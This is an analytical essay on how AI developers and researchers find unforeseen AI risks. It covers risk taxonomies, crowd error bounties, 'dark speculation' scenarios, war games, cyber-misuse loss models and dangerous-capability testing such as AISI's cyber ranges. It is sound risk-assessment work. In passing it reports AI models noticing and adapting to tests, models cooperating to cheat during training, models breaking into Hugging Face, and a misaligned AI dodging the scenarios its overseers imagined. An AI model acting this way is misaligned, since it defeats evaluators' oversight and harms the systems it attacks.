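A team can also start from an existing risk taxonomy, which sorts risks into categories. Koessler and Schuett recommend taxonomies more strongly than any other method of identifying risks. They distinguish taxonomies, which are based on data, from typologies, which are based on concepts, but in practice people often mix the two.

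Classifying the dangers people have already described can help them find others. Researchers at Google DeepMind made a grid of AI accidents that pairs the technical causes of an AI system's harmful goals with the paths to catastrophe. When they sorted published scenarios into the grid, some combinations had none. Koessler and Schuett used a general typology of global catastrophes, in which the only AI risk was weaponization. They combined its categories and came up with another AI risk, in which food supplies break down because people have handed them over to AI systems and trust those systems too much.

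This can uncover a danger that nobody has named, but only if it fits the list's existing categories, because nothing in the list shows that a category is missing. Koessler and Schuett write that taxonomies "will most likely miss some risks or risk sources". They recommend that developers keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk and several taxonomies for each source of risk, and review them regularly, for instance every three or six months. Ziosi and colleagues take this as a warning about a "misleading sense of completeness".

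The problem gets worse when a company turns its taxonomy into a checklist, because someone filling in a checklist has little reason to think about risks that aren't on it. Koessler and Schuett suggest adding open-ended questions, but these take more expertise to answer, which defeats part of the purpose of a checklist.

### Hazard analysis for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, so they propose sampling the possibilities systematically. They divide the subject into a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances and the parts of the world it could affect. In what they call bottleneck analysis, assessors take one item at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for that system, and hold everything else fixed. For the coding agent, for example, assessors could keep its skills fixed, give it every permission that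 a user might plausibly grant, and look for harms that were impossible before. Assessors also check whether a risk from one item could worsen a risk from another.

This gives up depth for breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues say that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. For security, that seems right at the start of a search, when the worst mistake is to leave out a whole type of attack.

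Wisakanto and colleagues expect the method to uncover "unknown knowns", which people understand but have overlooked, and "known unknowns", which people know they do not understand. The drug-discovery case was arguably an unknown known, since the company already understood its toxicity models. For dangers that people neither know about nor understand, they suggest repeated assessment, adaptive threat modeling, and a generous safety margin in the risk estimate.

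Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the wider field and listed five open problems in identifying risks from the most advanced AI. They ask how developers can:

- give systematic attention to affordances, deployment settings and the way people use a model, as well as to its capabilities and tendencies;
- account for complex interactions and unknown risks, which existing techniques capture poorly;
- identify events that have no precedent, when incident databases are unrepresentative;
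- judge how well safeguards work when many of them have no long record of use;
- anticipate consequences early, when many harms appear only after other companies have built products on a model.

In their view, developers neglect affordances mainly because they don't apply the field's existing knowledge. Unknown risks and unprecedented events are a more fundamental problem because they challenge established risk management itself.

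### A million cases

Even with a perfect method for examining a case, a team would have too many cases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has 30 relevant capabilities. An attack combines three of them, uses one of 20 tools and has one of 15 kinds of target. The number of ways to choose three capabilities from 30 is

30 × 29 × 28 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 4,060

so the number of cases is

4,060 × 20 × 15 = 1,218,000

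One person who spent an hour on each case and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 600 years, and a team of 100 would need six. Adding one capability to the model would create another 130,500 cases, or 65 years of work for one person.

One hour per case is a guess, but a Finnish children's hospital provides some recent evidence on staff time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports the size of eight FMEA teams and the hours each spent. Together, the teams used about 100 hours of staff time to identify 59 ways that something could fail, or 1.7 hours for each. That is the time per hazard that made the list, though, and people can dismiss a useless idea much faster.

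No expert would work through all 1,218,000 cases. Most of them are silly, and a good security researcher can discard those in bulk. If experts could safely discard 99.9%, about 1,200 would remain, and one person could examine those in under eight months. The number of cases therefore proves little unless we also know whether experts discard the right ones.

Human experts have done fairly well at predicting broad categories of threat, such as those on Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 list. They have done less well with particular attacks. For example, Seunghyun Lee and another expert dismissed a browser exploit as too complex before Mythos Preview used the same method. Ruling out laborious plans is sensible when the attackers are human. But other experts with the same training would probably rule out the same plan, so adding them to the team would not help much. Two teams that each miss 40% of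 the dangers will together miss only 16% if their misses are independent, but still 40% if they have the same blind spots. The two antibiotic teams, for example, both overlooked omitted doses even though they worked in different hospitals.

People with a different background can prompt experts to consider what they have missed, as the chemical weapons specialists at Spiez did with their invitation. Shebl and colleagues sent their results to 56 professionals who were not on the FMEA teams. Only three replied, but one pointed out that the teams had forgotten to include checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight.

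### Scarce people and aging lists

Even in hospitals, it was hard to get the right people to take part. Shebl and colleagues originally invited 70 people, and 14 participated. In Finland, staff proposed 19 topics for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) over six months and completed eight. They dropped seven of the others because the participants had no time.

Secrecy makes it harder for experts to find threats from AI. Koessler and Schuett note that outside experts often need confidential information about a model. Some experts will not sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a company may withhold its most sensitive details even from those who do. A weapons specialist may know which step of a process usually fails but not be free to tell the developer, and the developer may not be free to describe the model. Ziosi and colleagues add that only a few well-resourced organizations can carry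 out rigorous outside evaluations. Realistic tests can be slow and expensive, particularly when they need many qualified participants. Tests in areas that touch on national security may also pose a risk themselves.

The model may have changed by the time a careful group of experts finishes its work. Koessler and Schuett recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts give independent estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. This can take from a couple of days to months. Reviewing a taxonomy every three months would be at the more frequent end of what they advise. But if a company on that schedule had finished a review on the day Anthropic published its reassuring Firefox results for Opus 4.6, its next review would have come about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

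A list can become outdated even if the model stays the same. In the illustrative example, one new tool adds 60,900 cases. Reports of past incidents help people update a list, but they also encourage people to treat the worst event so far as the worst one possible, which risk analysts call the Lucretius problem.

### Paying people to find mistakes

Ordinary people can find failures that a system's makers missed, if someone pays them for the right thing. One early experiment used a much simpler kind of AI, a program that flags web pages that contain hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and some forms are even rarer, such as hatred of dwarves or data miners. Even if the program is right 95% of the time, someone checking pages at random would have to read about 20,000 to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless. Reviewers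 can save time by concentrating on pages that the program classifies with low confidence, but then they tend to miss its high-confidence errors.

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) turned the search into a game. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, submitted pages that they thought the program would misjudge. They earned a cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for an error that trusted reviewers confirmed.

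The first versions did not work well. Workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict, so they could not tell whether they were playing well. When the researchers added instant feedback, workers went after harmless pages that the program had flagged, because those were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the program was wrong. In the final version, the researchers set a separate task for each kind of error and paid the most when the program had been most confident in its mistake.

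Of the pages that workers submitted to the hate speech program, 27% exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages chosen by the usual method, which samples across the program's range of confidence. For a second program that detected adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had been completely confident that the page was harmless. The workers' errors also had patterns that the researchers could train a model to recognize. That model did poorly on the errors from the usual sampling, which suggests that the workers had found a different type of mistake.

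The comparison slightly overstates the workers' performance, since it counts the pages they submitted but not the time they spent looking. The workers also knew they were looking for hate speech, a known category that the reviewers could recognize. The confident errors that Attenberg and colleagues called "unknown unknowns" were unexpected examples of a known problem. A bounty for unknown security threats would need a judge who could tell that a strange result was dangerous.

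Later researchers automated part of the search. In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues grouped examples by their features and by the model's confidence. An algorithm then chose which groups to explore, using feedback from a source of correct answers. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* used crowd workers again, this time alongside software. The software works out simple rules that approximate how a model makes its confident predictions, and workers try to invent an example that breaks a rule. In tests on three datasets, this method found errors more efficiently than the best earlier methods.

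Expert red teams have much more to search, because a coding agent can do anything its skills and tools allow, while the hate speech program could give only two answers. Wisakanto and colleagues say that red teamers often cannot tell whether they have brought out a model's full capabilities. They also criticize current red teaming for its patchy coverage of possible threats, and warn that more capable models may notice a test and adapt to it. So when a red team reports ten dangers, we still know little about how many remain. Adding human or AI testers allows more attempts, but somebody still has to decide which results are dangerous.

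## How can scenarios help with events that have never happened?

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government sends insurers invented terrorist attack scenarios and requires them to estimate their losses. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one from 2024, which describes a single attack on an American city and specifies the hour and the street corner. Each company had to estimate what it would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. The companies could not find the answer in their claims records because no such attack had happened.

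Carpenter and colleagues want permanent teams to do something similar for AI repeatedly. They call this "dark speculation" and intend it as a remedy for the Lucretius problem, which is people's tendency to assume that the biggest thing of any kind they have seen is the biggest there is. Nassim Taleb, who writes about extreme events, named the problem after the Roman poet who observed it. The mistake is especially easy to make with AI, because the worst possible loss may grow as models improve, and lesser attacks may become more common as attackers learn. In March 2026, someone who judged AI hacking by Anthropic's published Firefox results would have had two successful exploits as evidence.

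### Writers and underwriters

The method sorts catastrophes into three sets: those people have observed, those they have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". An event can move from the third set to the second when somebody thinks of it, and to the first when it happens. AI-designed poisons moved into the second set for the makers of the drug-discovery software when they received the invitation from Spiez. Under the model's assumptions, events never move back, because nobody forgets an idea and people write each one down in enough detail for others to use.

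The work goes in a cycle:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a nonprofit or a government body, writes one detailed story in which AI leads to a catastrophe. The story sets out which people and AI systems are involved and what each of them does.
2. A separate group of experienced underwriters reads it and estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real incidents and update their estimates for those.
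4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events.
5. It publishes the story and the numbers.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle starts again.

A useful scenario also includes a point where somebody could have prevented the loss by acting differently. For example, if a would-be attacker asks an AI model for help with a weapon, a developer who watches for such requests can intervene. Identifying these points gives the exercise some value even if the underwriters' estimates are poor.

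The terrorism exercise is a precedent for only half of the underwriters' job. In it, insurers estimate how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is, and likelihood is much harder to judge than cost without a record of past cases.

### What imagined events add to the estimate

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss from catastrophes:

*X*(*t*) = Σ *Zᵢ*, for *i* = 1 to *N*(*t*)

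Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by then, and *Zᵢ* is the loss from catastrophe number *i*. Catastrophes occur at random at a steady average rate, and one catastrophe doesn't change the chance of another. The losses are independent of one another and come from the same distribution. On these assumptions, the expected loss per year is the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe.

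The paper's "process-knowable" estimate does this calculation for observed and imagined events and adds the results. The numbers here are invented:

| Events | Rate per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.1 | $2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Imagined | 0.01 | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Unimagined | Unknown | Unknown | Counted as zero |
| **Total** | | | **$0.7 billion** |

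An analyst who relied on history alone would estimate $0.2 billion. Fifty years of records might not correct that estimate. They would contain about five events of the observed kind, but even if the underwriters had the rate of the imagined kind exactly right, there would be a 61% chance that the records contained none of that kind.

The model also includes a probability *π* that the analyst notices an imagined event without any organized speculation. If *π* is 20%, the analyst's estimate rises to $0.3 billion, which is still $0.4 billion too low. Carpenter and colleagues expect such analysts to improve with time, so organized speculation should help most in its early rounds.

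The imagined event increases the year-to-year variation in losses even more than it increases the expected loss. If every event costs exactly its average, the variance of the annual loss is the rate multiplied by the square of the loss, which is 0.4 for the observed events and 25 for the imagined one. Adding the imagined event therefore raises the standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, from about $0.6 billion to $5 billion. The expected loss becomes three and a half times as large and the standard deviation eight times as large, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much money to hold in reserve.

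In these results, the analyst who ignores imagined events gets a lower estimate than the one who includes them, but the lower estimate is too low only if the underwriters are roughly right. Neither estimate accounts for events that nobody imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have completed many rounds may become overconfident about what remains.

The model also assumes that the hardest step, imagining a new event, succeeds whenever the agency pays the cost of a round. Real teams may pay the same cost and produce a variation on something they already know, or favor whatever is most dramatic. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using varied teams and auditing how they work. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it keeps producing new scenarios. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how a team would get an idea that none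 of its members has had, so dark speculation is a better method for recording and weighing new dangers than for thinking of them.

### The 2018 scenarios and what followed

One early set of AI scenarios is now old enough to check against what has happened since. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues drew on a 2017 workshop in Oxford and considered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years. They said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and people would certainly invent other malicious uses. At the time, they knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

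The cybersecurity scenarios have proved the most accurate. In one, AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of exploits, as Claude Mythos Preview now does. The report illustrated this with a fictional story about WannaLaugh, ransomware that criminals keep supplying with new AI-discovered exploits. Fully patched computers mostly resist it, but older phones and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to get their data back. Defenders stop the outbreak by breaking into infected machines to remove the program, but wreck millions more devices in the process.

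No outbreak quite like WannaLaugh seems to have happened, and the technology developed differently than in the story. The story's exploits come from specialized bug-hunting programs with neural networks added to guide them, whereas Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. A reader who took the 2018 story seriously would have prepared for exploits found by AI, but would have watched for them from specialized tools rather than general-purpose models.

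Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to give unskilled people the abilities of experts. Their example was a self-aiming sniper rifle, but the clearest case so far is in hacking, where the Anthropic engineers got an exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. Real attackers have used AI too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites Anthropic's account of what the company called the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign. One of the physical scenarios, in which a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb joins a ministry's own robots and kills the finance minister, has no well-known counterpart.

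None of the report's scenarios involved AI designing a chemical or biological weapon, although the drug-discovery experiment took place only three years later. The report also covered only harm that a person or organization intended, which excluded events like the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. That limit was deliberate, and every report needs limits, but a team that uses the same ones every time will keep missing whatever lies outside them.

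The 2018 report is hard to grade more precisely because its scenarios came without probabilities. A heading such as "more sophisticated automation of hacking" describes something that was almost bound to happen eventually. If underwriters had estimated how often each scenario would occur and how much it would cost, we could now say which ones they had misjudged.

### Rehearsing the response

War games put people in a scenario and have them decide what to do. The research organization RAND has run hundreds of them about advanced AI, according to its page *"Day After" AGI Games*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four runs, participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed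 China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might already have spread too far for an effective response.

A second RAND series dealt with biology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases an AI-generated virus and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones stronger, and their policy advice depended on which view they held.

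The European exercises were closer to an ordinary policy problem. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026), Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report on three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks, and the players' own government had funded its developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government lost its influence over the first company. Because the officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they had to rely on what the developer told them.

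These discoveries are useful, but they concern the response. The organizers had chosen the threat in advance, so the games could not reveal one they had missed. The same limit will probably apply to the joint exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed to hold in October 2026. Sellers (2026), in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*, notes that the planned scenarios look a lot like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have been modeling for years.

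Players in a game are more likely to discover a new danger if they act as the attackers. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an earlier RAND study in which teams played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. But the organizers had told the teams what kind of attack to plan, and Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same people would later have found a deadlier weapon, or another way to use the model to cause mass harm.

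### Putting numbers on familiar attacks

The most detailed attempt to attach numbers to AI misuse scenarios so far comes from the nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies four factors:

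*annual loss* = *attackers* × *attempts per attacker* × *chance of success* × *damage per success*

Because the factors multiply, the expected loss would be five times as large if AI raised each one by 50%. To find the chance of success, the team broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker had to succeed at every step.

The team then needed to estimate how each factor would change as AI improved. It invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. The experts worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor, they estimated the effect of an AI model that could solve a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Then they discussed their reasons and estimated again. This scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight scenarios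 the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI available in late 2025 increased the expected loss, with the largest increase in phishing. The expected loss fell in the other two, elite espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, where the simulated experts suggested that AI might hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues suspect that part of the decrease is an artifact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the original data, which cut off the largest losses. The models predicted much larger losses if AI could solve every task on both benchmarks, and Mythos Preview has since come close to that level on Cybench.

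The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. Its choice of scenarios is a more basic problem for unknown risks. The team favored attacks that had been common in the past and dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. That makes sense for a first model, since common attacks have the most data. But it introduces a form of the Lucretius problem, and AI could make some of the dropped combinations realistic.

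The arithmetic has the same bias. If no amateurs currently attack a certain kind of target, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any AI improvement still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and say entirely novel threats would need a different approach. Dark speculation avoids the problem by adding a new event to the total, but analysts then have to guess the event's rate with nothing to base it on.

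### Can anyone trust the numbers?

That guess is the weakest part of the method. In the invented example, the total expected loss would be $0.25 billion if the underwriters' rate of 0.01 a year were ten times too high, and $5.2 billion if it were ten times too low. Carpenter and colleagues admit that estimates for imagined catastrophes get no "reality check". To account for this, they add random error to the underwriters' loss figures. Because the errors average out to zero, they increase the uncertainty without changing the expected loss.

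The SaferAI study gives a reason to doubt the assumption that errors average out. Its human and simulated experts roughly agreed on the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, with an average difference of under 6%. On quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. In some comparisons, the humans' estimate of the increase in total loss was more than ten times the simulated one, so the two groups can't both be right on average. One human expert estimated that AI would reduce a factor to a third of its starting value, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

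Another worry is that a good story sounds more likely than it is. Each uncertain detail makes a story less likely. If a story has five such details and each has a 50% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 3% chance. People often feel that added detail makes a story more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Dark speculation is exposed to this mistake because underwriters cannot price an attack without knowing where it happens and what it damages. They could be asked to estimate the cost of the specific story but the rate of the whole class of similar events, though the story would then have to be typical of its class.

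Carpenter and colleagues consider writers who exaggerate, though they do not discuss the psychology of detail. They propose keeping writers and underwriters apart, so that underwriters who had no part in a frightening story can read it skeptically and give it a rate close to zero. This should help if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. The paper also considers the case in which they are not, where a single overestimated catastrophe can push the total past a "red line", the point at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. This is most likely in the early rounds, when each story carries more weight.

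### Stories that attackers can read

Carpenter and colleagues concede that malicious people might learn from dark speculation or set up their own version of it. They add that a misaligned AI system might avoid the scenarios its overseers had imagined and choose something else. They conclude that some speculation should stay private, even though secrecy makes scenarios harder to share and combine.

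This conflicts with the rest of their proposal. The basic cycle includes publishing every story with its estimates, and the paper argues that a new and realistic story is a public good that companies will produce too rarely. An agency could publish the kind of event and its likely cost but withhold the steps, much as the drug-discovery team and its editors removed details from their paper. Underwriters could probably estimate the cost from that. But to estimate the likelihood, they would need to know how hard each step is, which is also what an attacker would most want to know.

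## What can dangerous-capability evaluations find, and what do they miss?

Shevlane and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, much as makers of drugs, cars and airliners test their products. To get early warning, a developer would test the weaker models that led up to a large new model before training it. The developer would then test the new model at intervals during training, before release and afterwards, because users might find new applications or new ways to prompt it. A worrying result could be a reason to pause training, build a smaller model or hold back the release.

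They expected unknown threat models to be a particular problem with very capable AI models, which could find creative strategies. They also worried that people would trust the tests too much and release a risky model because it passed. They considered testing necessary but not sufficient, and the later disputes are mostly about how much assurance a passed test provides.

### One test from start to finish

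*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a decision that somebody has to make, such as whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official in its example worries that the system could help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure, but cares only about the next year and one jurisdiction. These limits rule out some tests, such as a nuclear scenario if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants.

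For the threat model, Gekker and colleagues next choose an insider, a developer at the infrastructure company, and ask what this person lacks. An insider can already program and knows something about the network, so there is little point in testing whether the AI can teach programming or scout the company from outside. The insider lacks skill in lateral movement, which means using one computer on a network to take over more important ones.

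Testers can't let a model attack a real power company, so they give it a proxy task, a safe substitute that should require the same skill. Good proxies are hard to design. When the task is to find a software flaw, the model may remember the flaw from its training data or, if it can search the web, look up a newer one. Testers can turn off web access, but then the test no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers have the internet.

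The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a proxy that suits the insider example quite well, although it built the proxy for more general use. "The Last Ones" is a cyber range, meaning a simulated network for practising attacks. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes what happened in April 2026 when testers gave Mythos Preview access to the range and told it to attack. As part of the elicitation, they let it use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

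Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI also used capture-the-flag challenges, shorter puzzles in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

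The testers then compare the score with a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. Gekker and colleagues recommend agreeing on the threshold in advance to avoid arguments about it after the results are in. For the insider example, one threshold they suggest is the ability to move through the network with a high chance of evading standard security software. Testers cannot use The Last Ones to tell whether a model has reached that level, because the range has no active defenders and lacks many common security tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms.

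AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it network access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences. The official in the example would have strong evidence about a badly protected water company but very little about a well-protected one.

The official would also know nothing about the possibilities the designers had dropped, such as outside attackers or routes to the same harm that don't involve lateral movement. Those omissions are sensible for a single decision. But *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the real attack requires the skill the task tests.

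### What each kind of test assumes about the attacker

Testers make assumptions about the attacker even when they don't write them down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares automated tests, expert red teaming and human uplift trials with these assumptions in mind.

In an automated test, the model works alone on questions or tasks. One biology test has 322 questions, written by virologists with PhDs, about the practical know-how that laboratory work requires. Such tests are easy to repeat on every new model, but they leave out the person using it. On The Last Ones, the model gets one instruction and no further help. A real attacker can notice a mistake, supply a missing fact and ask again, so the test may understate what the attacker and the model could do together. Biology tests can instead overstate it, because a model's high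 score on written questions doesn't mean that the person reading the answers could carry out the work.

When testers choose a scoring rule, they also make an assumption about how much time and money the attacker has. Zhang asks whether they should count a success within five attempts or within 100. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 10% within five attempts and about 87% within 100.

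Expert red teaming assumes an attacker about as skilled as the people doing the testing. Experts can follow up a strange answer, so of the three methods it has the best chance of finding a danger nobody had listed. The results depend heavily on who takes part and what resources they have. It can also be hard to separate the model's contribution from the expert's.

A human uplift trial measures that contribution directly. Researchers give the same task to two similar groups, only one of which can use the model, and compare the results. In a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only ordinary web search. The laboratory trial with 153 participants, however, found no significant benefit. The trials used different models and participants,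 but the results probably differed in large part because one trial tested knowledge and the other tested laboratory work. Uplift trials are a poor way to look for new threats because researchers have to choose a fixed task in advance to be able to compare the groups.

Developers are often vague in their policies about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang found that the AI company Magic described its attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Other companies wrote only "low-skilled" or named no attacker. Testers who don't know which attacker they are imitating can't say how many attempts would be realistic or how much help to give the model.

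### Starting from a threat or from a skill

The insider example is threat-first testing because it starts with a written path to harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes two common forms. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify the step that stops most attackers, and testers check whether a model can get attackers past it. In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of the attack in a safe setting, so the test doesn't depend on experts having identified the right step.

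In capability-first testing, evaluators track a broad skill and then ask what someone could do with it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, tracks hacking skill by the length of the tasks that models can finish. AISI used a collection of short hacking tasks, each testing a specific skill. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model would complete 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limited number of tokens, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

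If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then in a year it grows by a factor of

2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time *d* was 8 months, which implies that the tasks models can complete get nearly three times as long each year. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take a human more than eight hours, so the collection could no longer be used to measure the limit of the model's ability.

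Testers can find that an AI can now work for hours without help even if they have no threat model. That finding gives people a reason to ask what a criminal could do with this ability, and the answer may be a threat that nobody has written down. Capability-first testing is therefore the better approach when people know about a skill but have not recognized its dangerous use. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognize that use, as the drug-discovery case showed.

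In a recent case from biology, the capability came first, and people could then ask who might misuse it. CSIS describes research from August 2026 in which scientists used AI models trained on genetic data to design thousands of bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. CSIS points out that the method required expert researchers, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory screening, so it would help a well-equipped laboratory far more than a novice.

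Threat-first testing works better when people know the threat and want to test whether a model can carry it out. The testers have a specific goal, so they can keep changing the prompts and tools until the model succeeds or they run out of ideas. A model that falls just short on a broad benchmark might succeed with that much effort from the testers. But they will not look for any other harm, however capable the model is.

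One form of capability-first testing can cover threats nobody has thought of. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, a developer compares a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model does worse on everything, it is probably no more dangerous than the old one, even by routes nobody has described. This is most convincing when the public has used the older model for a long time, because millions of users will have tried more ideas than any panel of experts could. The method can't help with the most capable models, because there is no stronger model to compare them with. It can also fail if a generally weaker model has one unusual strength. For instance, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify biological threats that people miss.

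Both approaches can miss abilities that depend on the setting. AISI's ranges put a single agent on the network, so they would not measure a skill that appears only when many agents cooperate. OpenAI's models cooperated in this way when they built a channel to cheat during training.

### Does a failed test mean the model can't do it?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises behind many arguments that a model is safe. The first is that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it doesn't show in testing. The second is that weaker versions of a dangerous capability, which they call precursors, will appear before the capability itself. They argue that developers cannot justify either premise well enough to rely on it.

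The trouble with the first premise is that success and failure are not equally informative. If a model breaks into a test system, it can break into that system. If it doesn't, the cause could be the prompt, the tools, the time limit or the model, and no established method tells testers whether they have tried hard enough. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. These examples show how far the bound can move:

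| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold around GPT-4 Turbo, on a benchmark of memory flaws | Exploited 5% | Exploited 71%, or 100% with repeated attempts |
| The token limit for the leading models of mid-2026, from 2.5 million to 50 million per task | Time horizon of about 2 hours | Time horizon of about 14 hours |
| The version of Mythos Preview, on The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts |
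| The version of Mythos Preview, on a second range called Cooling Tower | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts |

Barnett and Thiergart use the GPT-4 Turbo figures. Google's Project Naptime left the model unchanged but gave it a better scaffold. Anyone who had relied on the first result would have believed that the model could exploit only one flaw in 20.

The finding in AISI's *More compute, more capability* is more worrying because the models were recent and the change, a higher token limit, was so simple. It raised the time horizon from 2 hours to 14, which is about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the February rate of 4.7 months per doubling. A tester who used the lower limit could report a result that was already a year out of date.

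Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that resemble a serious attack. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a small limit understates both what models can do and how much they have improved. AISI still sometimes uses a small limit because, without one, the best models succeed so often on its short tasks that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

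More computing does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computing limit. The gains seem largest in areas such as coding, hacking and mathematics, where a model can check and correct its own work.

The last two rows of the table come from a later version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received within weeks of its first report. The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If two equally good versions had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the later version would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is harder to attribute to luck, because a single success shows that the model can do it.

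Cooling Tower also shows how a proxy task can mislead. It simulates an attack on an industrial control system, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers. AISI warned at the time that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, though someone who saw only the score might well have concluded that it was.

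Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities. That is right about what a model could do in principle, but too pessimistic about misuse, as they partly concede. To judge whether criminals could misuse a model, testers only need to be better than the criminals at bringing out its abilities. Testers may have a version without safety training, permission to train it further and a much larger budget. If the model still fails and giving it more tokens no longer helps, that is decent evidence that a small gang will not succeed with it next month.

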